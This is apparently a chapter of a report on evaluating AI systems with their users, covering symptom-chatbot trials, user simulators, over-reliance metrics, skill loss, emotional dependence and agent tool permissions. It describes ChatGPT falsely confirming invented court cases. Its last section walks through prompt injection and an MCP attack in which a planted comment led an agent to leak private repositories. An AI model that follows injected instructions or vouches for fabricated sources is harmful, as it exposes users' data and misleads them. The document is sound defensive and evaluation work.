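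There is good evidence that a chatbot diagnoses more accurately when it asks the user questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. The user led the conversation in one version, and the chatbot drew out more information in the other four, through follow-up questions or a minimum number of exchanges. A result counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. The study addresses the first loss but not the second, because it scored the chatbot's diagnoses and not what people did with them. It also had no group without a chatbot.

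At least one newer product still had trouble choosing the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases and no users. The service recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, although it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, as a real patient's account easily could.

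Other recent studies found a benefit. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, 25.6% of answers changed for the better and 2.4% for the worse, a net gain of 23.2 points. Some of the improvement might have come from the second try, because no one revised without seeing an analysis. Participants also read a finished analysis instead of having to extract it through conversation, which removes the first loss found in the medical trial.

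Doctors may benefit too. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials, including an early one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) draws on 736 paired decisions by 46 doctors and finds that AI help made them more accurate, though they sometimes accepted wrong output.

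These results make it likely that current models improve some people's decisions. They are weaker evidence that the models help members of the public decide whether to go to hospital because, unlike the Oxford trial, none of these studies combines ordinary users, open conversation and a control group without the chatbot.

### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues needed almost eight weeks to collect their data, which is too long for a company that rewrites its chatbot's instructions every week. Many benchmarks therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays a human user. It can hold thousands of conversations quickly and play the same patient for every version of a product, without exposing a real person to bad advice.

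Simulated patients did not accurately predict how real people would do in the medical trial. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and ran 300 conversations between it and the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how difficult real people found it, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would not have corrected them.

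In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in more detail. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that normally uses a simulated customer, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent throughout.

Their similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer clarifies things, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each behaviour score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain polite words. If that share is *a* for the simulator and *b* for people, the score is

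100 × 2 × min(*a*, *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Equal rates give 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for a score of about 48.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its success rate with real ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, found the gap between the two rates in each band, and subtracted the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, from 100. For the sixth score, a model and the human customers rated the same conversations on qualities such as efficiency, and the researchers subtracted the average difference in their ratings from 100.

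The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores for people come from comparing separate groups of human customers with each other, and they are below 100 because people also differ from one another.

| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
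| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index (average) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. An evaluator who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed may not care whether the simulator says "please" too often, and DeepSeek was within four points of people on outcomes. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each score as well as the average.

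The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A likely reason is that simulators tend to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. The study did not change one behaviour at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes to the difference. The automatic scoring is also questionable, since human customers thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful.

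A more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. In one small test, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some behaviours became more realistic, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training simulated users on real conversations has worked better. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their participants' conversations about 237 of the questions, then tested it as a simulated user on the other 159. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But Llama's own accuracy without a user already had a correlation of 0.61 with its users' results, so even the trained simulator added little for that model.

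### Which users the simulator resembles

An average over all users can also hide large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group.

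The simulator also predicted success less accurately for the group that the agent served worse. Its average error across levels of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the others. A company that tested only with simulated customers would probably miss the disparity. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

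Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderately difficult ones look easier. Some of this could be chance. They graded difficulty by running each task five times with a simulated user, and a task that the system fails all five times will often go better on later attempts, whoever the user is. This effect can't easily explain the gap between the dialects, because both groups worked from the same tasks.

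Simulators can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with real users, where the user was more often the cause. A team relying on the simulator would focus on the agent's own mistakes and might not make the agent check what a confused customer meant.

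### A trial that measures joint performance

Suppose a health service wants to offer a symptom chatbot on its website. Its evaluators could recruit people like the expected patients, with enough older people and speakers of different dialects to report results for each group. They would then randomly assign each person to use the chatbot, exactly as it will appear on the website, or to get no help. Random assignment makes the two sets of people comparable. It also avoids asking the same people before and after, when having a second try could itself change their results.

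"Unaided" needs a definition, because it can mean without the system or without any help. For deciding whether to launch, the best comparison is whatever people would otherwise use, which will often be a search engine. Comparing with guesses made without any help measures how much any source of information adds. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a Chinese trial that compares people who use the chatbot DeepSeek with people who use a search engine, and also with their own first guesses. The trial also includes the model alone and doctors.

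The health service's evaluators also need a system-alone arm, in which the chatbot receives the full text of each case. They could add a second version that gives it only the opening messages real participants wrote. If the chatbot does well on the full cases but badly on the opening messages, it probably needs to ask more questions. If it names the right care in conversation but people choose something else, the problem lies in how it presents its advice. The main outcome should be the level of care people choose, with too little and too much counted separately, because staying at home with a brain haemorrhage is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

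The trial has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. If 43% of the unaided arm choose the right care, about 390 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 53%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement to 48% would take about 1,550 per arm. A trial with written cases can reveal a useless or harmful chatbot before anyone depends on it, but even a large one can't replace data on real patients after release.

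Once the evaluators have the human results, they can run a simulator on the same cases and check whether it reproduces those results, including how people rank different versions of the chatbot and the results for each group of users. They should test the simulator on conversations that weren't used to improve it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. If the simulator passes, the evaluators can use it to screen the weekly changes to the chatbot's instructions. They would need to check it against people again for a new model, a redesigned screen or a new group of patients.

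## Over-reliance and dependence

Joint performance measures how often people reach the right answer with an AI system's help, but opposite problems can produce the same score. Suppose 70% of a symptom chatbot's users choose the right care. The other 30% may have believed wrong advice or ignored correct advice. A developer would address the first problem by making errors easier to notice and the second by making good advice more convincing, but either remedy could make the other problem worse.

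### What counts as over-reliance

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish the two because either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the adviser's suggestion because it seems the best available. An evaluator can observe reliance directly but has to ask people about trust.

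Whether someone relied too much or too little depends on who was right:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right at first | The AI confirms the answer | Switching is over-reliance |
| Person was wrong at first | Keeping the first answer is under-reliance | Neither has the right answer |

Some researchers define over-reliance more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, applies the term whenever users accept incorrect advice, even if they would have been wrong anyway. The narrower definition is usually more useful for a safety evaluation because it covers only cases where the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The broader definition is also useful because the AI's error may be more dangerous than the person's own.

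Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, one for each kind of mistake in the table:

right advice adopted = times people switched to the right answer ÷ times they were wrong at first and the AI was right

wrong advice resisted = times people kept the right answer ÷ times they were right at first and the AI was wrong

In an invented example, a hospital gives its doctors 1,000 cases with known answers. The doctor and the AI are both right in 450 cases and make the same mistake in 50. In 400 cases the doctor is wrong at first and the AI is right, and in the other 100 the doctor is right at first and the AI is wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, the doctors switch to the right answer in 280 of the 400 cases (70%) and keep their own right answer in 45 of the 100 (45%). The assistant helps overall, because the doctors' right answers rise from 550 to 775, but it also leads them to abandon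 a right answer in 55 cases.

Both measures require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise, an evaluator can't tell whether the AI persuaded a doctor or the doctor already agreed with it. But writing down an answer first may make people think harder than they normally would, and then defend what they wrote. On a busy ward, where a doctor may read the AI's answer before forming a view, over-reliance could be worse than such a test suggests.

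Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised the share of correct advice that people adopted from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. It hardly changed the share of wrong advice that they resisted (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

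Doctors appear to adopt right advice more readily than wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%). Their assistant cited sources, and they rated whether each source supported its answer. When the assistant was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

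The counts are small, and the study didn't assign supportive citations at random. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Still, the result is a warning for developers who add citations as a safety feature, because a citation helps only if readers notice when it doesn't support the answer.

Explanations have similarly mixed effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The form of the explanation may matter more than whether one is given. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a randomised experiment in which step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow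 wrong advice.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The doctors in the invented hospital accept more than half of the wrong advice they could have resisted, so it would be natural to tell them to rely on the AI less. That would probably be a mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as

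γ = P(person chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

The hospital's doctors disagreed with the AI in 500 cases and switched in 280 + 55 = 335 of them, so γ is 67%. A doctor who always knew which of the two was right would switch in 400 cases, or 80%. The doctors therefore rely on the AI too little overall, even though they accept too much of its wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues measure the cost of each problem by comparing four scores. *B* is the score people actually get. *R* is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers with the information available. *R*ᵐ is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as these people do, but in the best-chosen cases. *R*₀ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. The losses are then

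reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Among the 500 disagreements, a doctor with perfect judgement gets all 500 right, and one who always follows the AI gets 400. A doctor with perfect judgement who switched only 335 times would get 335 + 100 = 435. The real doctors got 280 + 45 = 325. Their reliance loss is (500 − 435)/100 = 0.65 and their discrimination loss is (435 − 325)/100 = 1.10, so they lose more by switching in the wrong cases than by switching too rarely.

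The doctors would even have scored higher by always following the AI, with 400 right answers instead of 325. But they would then have accepted all 100 of its wrong answers, instead of 55. Whether always following the AI is safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The doctors now make 120 errors of their own in addition to the 55 they accept from the AI, so their present behaviour is safer only if an error accepted from the AI does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one of their own. Guo and colleagues' framework can include these differences in harm in the score.

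Perfect judgement is an unrealistic standard because some errors show no signs that a doctor could notice. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for *R* from the data. They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have achieved little. In another, which also used fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgement. An evaluator should check how much people's judgement could have added before concluding that they failed to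 contribute.

### Whether people learn from the system's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people stop following an assistant that keeps misleading them only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on it.

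When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of wrong answers did not make the model less persuasive.

The questions were unusually hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants could seldom recognise an error themselves. An experienced doctor asking about a familiar drug is better able to notice one. The experiment more closely resembles a member of the public asking a legal or medical question, who may never find out that the answer was wrong. Five conversations are also far fewer than a regular user has.

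An organisation can provide or withhold feedback. In the methotrexate example, the doctor learns that the assistant was wrong because the pharmacist phones the ward. If the pharmacist had quietly corrected the dose instead, the patient would have been just as safe that night, but the doctor would have had no reason to be more careful with the assistant's next answer.

### When errors become rarer

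A better model can make over-reliance look worse while making people safer. Suppose an assistant gets 20% of its answers wrong and its users accept 55% of the errors. In 1,000 answers, they accept 110 of the 200 errors. A new version gets 2% wrong. Its users have learned that it is nearly always right, so they accept 90% of its errors, or 18 out of 20. They now accept a larger share of the errors, but 84% fewer errors in total.

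The number of accepted errors is the better figure for predicting harm over the next month, provided that the errors are about as serious as before and people use the assistant about as much. Neither condition is certain to hold. For example, if the new version's reputation led people to ask seven times as many questions, they would accept 126 errors, up from 110.

The acceptance rate shows how much protection users provide, which matters most when the model gets worse. A faulty update or an unfamiliar group of patients could raise the error rate back to 20%. If users still accepted 90% of errors, 180 would get through in every 1,000 answers, many more than with the old assistant. A hospital that names its doctors' judgement as a safeguard therefore needs to know the acceptance rate, even if its doctors accept few errors now.

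Rare errors also make the acceptance rate harder to measure. An evaluator who wants to see how people respond to 100 wrong answers would have to wait for about 5,000 answers from the new version, so inserting errors deliberately is much quicker.

### Trials with planted wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

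Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know the group assignments marked the answers. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

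Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect within those three was presumably larger. It was about 28 points if the flawed advice made no difference to the other three.

The trial shows that doctors give worse answers after wrong advice than after right advice, even when they have had training and are free to ignore it. It can't show that they would have done better with no AI, because every participant had access to one. Part of the 14-point gap may come from the second group missing the help of correct advice, rather than from harm done by the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice brought diagnostic accuracy significantly below it.

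Experience offers some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

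| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images, although they read such images for a living. These figures also compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under right advice, so they don't measure how much harm the wrong advice did by itself.

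Errors were far more common in both experiments than they would be in a marketable product. They appeared in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms. A doctor who notices one bad error becomes warier of the next answer, so people may accept a larger share of errors in normal work, where errors are rare. On the other hand, nobody's health depended on these answers, and doctors may check more carefully when treating a real patient. A planted-case test in a working hospital would avoid both problems.

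### Signs of over-reliance in users' behaviour

A company can't keep planting errors in its customers' work to test for over-reliance, so it would be useful to recognise over-reliance from behaviour alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people using a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false facts about the trip, and to defend them if a participant objected. They counted the false details that ended up in each person's work. For the ranking, they compared people's results with and without the chatbot.

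Liu and colleagues used a program to group similar stretches of activity, then identified five patterns among groups whose members over-relied a lot or very little. In trip planning, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and worked on specific passages instead of moving large blocks of text. In the ranking task, some people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while others hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong ranking.

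The study reports patterns rather than a single effect size, and some of the groups are small (the one that kept returning to the chatbot had seven members). The differences are also correlations. People who are short of time or not very interested in Copenhagen may both paste more and check less. If so, a product that made pasting harder would annoy them without making them more careful. The researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that participants would need the chatbot's help.

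A larger difficulty for a company is that users behave the same way whether the answer they paste is right or wrong. Rapid pasting may show that users aren't checking answers, but it is over-reliance only when the answer is wrong and the user could have done better. The logs don't record either of these facts.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually clear record of people pasting wrong answers from language models, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. The models sometimes invent a case, with a plausible name, date and quotation.

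The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the law with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief without checking the cases. The brief, filed in a federal court in New York in March 2023, cited several decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was and that the others were in the standard legal databases. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

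Schwartz checked the answer with the same system that had produced it. Searching a legal database would have taken him a few minutes and would not have depended on the model. Liu and colleagues' hesitant participants made the same mistake.

In that case the other side noticed the failure before it affected the ruling, but that does not always happen. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on decisions that did not exist. The lawyer, the opponent and the judge could each have looked them up.

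Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with invented material of this kind. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, involving both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

The database shows that people have repeatedly filed AI-invented cases in many courts, and a public decision supports each entry. It can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, because it omits invented cases that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented cases they removed before filing. The number of entries could grow because more people use AI, because they use it less carefully, or because judges check more often. A law firm could estimate its own rate by planting invented citations in draft briefs, counting how many its reviewers catch, and removing the rest before filing.

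### Skill loss

Dependence develops more slowly than over-reliance. People depend on a system when they come to need it for something they could once do on their own, or when they find it hard to stop using it. They can depend on a system that is always right, so measures based on its wrong answers would miss the problem until the system became unavailable.

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI here is software that marks suspicious spots on the video, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021 and continued to do some examinations without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Margaret Zhou, 2025) summarises their results. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma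 in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out several weaknesses in the study. The patients in the two periods differed, and adjustment may not have removed every difference. It is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Rates of advanced adenomas and of cancer did not fall.

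A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

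| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, also found no sign of skill loss.

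These results make a large and general loss of skill less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for patient differences. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare both groups without it.

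The results may not carry over to language models. A tool that marks a spot on a video still leaves the doctor to handle the instrument and judge the tissue, whereas a chatbot can do all the work of a diagnosis or a legal argument.

### Emotional dependence

Some people depend on a chatbot more for company than for help with tasks, and questionnaires can measure the two kinds of dependence separately. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, tested a questionnaire with six statements about each kind. For example, one statement about tasks is that the person feels less confident making decisions without the model, and one about relationships is that they treat it as a genuine companion. Answers from 386 regular or self-described dependent users in Spain confirmed that the two kinds are related but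 distinct. Tran and colleagues note that on older scales, which borrow from research on addiction, someone who uses a model heavily to save time could get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. All these scales rely on self-report, so the scores may not reflect how people would manage without the model.

To study emotional dependence, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence. The voices seemed to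 reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

The random assignment supports conclusions about voices and topics, but not that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes and lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Four weeks may be too short to observe a habit that forms over a year.

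Anthropic's study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), automatically classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential for "disempowerment". This is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their own values. For example, a user might ask Claude to write a message to their partner and appear to send it unchanged. The study found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though it was more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands with severe potential daily.

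The study used real conversations, so it avoids the artificial tasks and short daily sessions of an experiment. But a transcript contains only what the user typed, and researchers can seldom tell from it whether the user acted on the advice, regretted it or would have done the same without it. The study therefore measures the potential for disempowerment and can confirm actual disempowerment in only some cases. It also found that this potential had increased over time, which could reflect a change in Claude, in its users or in what they were willing to discuss. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and ask about their lives outside the chat. User ratings are a poor substitute, because people rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment more highly.

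## Tools, permissions and what an agent can reach

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. The damage depends on which tools the agent has and what the software behind them allows.

### From a request to an action

A language model produces only text, so its scaffold has to turn some of that text into actions. If the hospital let its assistant enter prescriptions, a single *tool call* would go like this:

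1. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. After reading the doctor's message, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "create prescription" with a patient number, a drug and a dose.
2. The scaffold compares the request with its rules. It can allow the request, refuse it or ask a person to approve it.
3. The scaffold sends an allowed request to the ordering software with a credential, often a long secret code called a *token*. The ordering software checks that the token permits the action, then carries it out.
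4. The ordering software returns the result as text, and the scaffold adds it to what the model reads next. The model then writes another request or replies to the doctor.

An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task. The checks in steps 2 and 3 use different information. Many coding agents have a tool that can run any command on the user's computer, and it is hard to write rules that sort every possible command into safe and unsafe. The service at the other end receives a valid token but no information about the task the user set.

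Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a service, so ten applications and 100 services could need 1,000 connectors. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces these with a common format. Each service offers a server that lists its tools, and any compatible application can connect to it. In December 2025, when Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, the company counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems download such kits repeatedly.

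MCP makes it easy to add a tool to an agent, but the organisation still has to decide what the tool should be able to do and whether it is safe to combine with the agent's existing tools.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A model reads tool results as text, along with its instructions. In a *prompt injection* attack, an outsider puts text that looks like an instruction into something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow it instead of the user's request. Developers train models to ignore such text, and a scaffold can label it as untrusted, but neither method works every time.

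What an injected instruction can achieve depends on the agent's tools. In June 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, warned of what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Suppose the hospital's assistant can read patient records and outside referral letters. A malicious letter might distort its summary of a case, but the records stay in the hospital. If the assistant can also send email, the letter could make it send the records to a stranger. If it can read the letters and send email but can't open records, the only confidential information it can leak is in the letters.

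The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak in May 2025 with an agent connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. The researchers posted a comment on a user's public project. When the user asked the agent to look at the project's comments, it copied information from the user's private projects into the public one. Reading comments, opening private projects and publishing changes are all ordinary features, and a single MCP server provided all three.

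A review that approves tools one at a time will therefore miss some dangers. An agent with 20 tools has 1,140 possible sets of three, too many to examine by hand. A more practical method is to label each tool by whether it reads private data, brings in untrusted text or sends anything out, and then look for agents whose tools together have all three labels. Reviewers need to label carefully because some tools send information out even though they weren't designed to. For example, a tool that only loads web pages still sends requests to other people's computers.

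Combinations can also be dangerous when nobody is attacking. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, catalogues 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, and a catalogue of cases can't show how often it happens.

### Four properties an evaluator can measure

Four properties of a deployment determine how much harm an agent's tools can do:

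| Property | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable actions | Everything that would succeed if the agent tried it | List the tools and every credential the agent could find, then try the actions on a copy of the system |
| Enforced limits | Actions that fail whatever the model writes | Send forbidden requests directly, without the model, and count how many succeed |
| Damage before a stop | The most that can be lost before a person or program intervenes | Measure how fast the agent can act and how long an intervention takes |
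| Reversibility | How much of the damage someone can undo, and how quickly | Destroy a copy, restore it, and record the time taken and the data lost |

An evaluator can measure the first two without running the model. For example, a short script can use the assistant's token to send the hospital's ordering software a request for a lethal dose. If the software accepts the request, only the model's judgement prevents the assistant from mistakenly ordering such a dose for a patient. An instruction in the system prompt never to order lethal doses doesn't count as an enforced limit, because the model can fail to follow it.

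An agent can often do more than its list of tools shows. If it can run commands and read files, it can use any password or token left in those files.

For the third property, if an agent does damage at a steady rate, the total damage is at most that rate multiplied by the time until something stops it. Stopping the agent quickly helps if it sends one wrong email a minute, but not if a single request can destroy everything. In that case, the only protections are a limit that applies before the request runs and a way to undo the damage afterwards.

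### The PocketOS deletion

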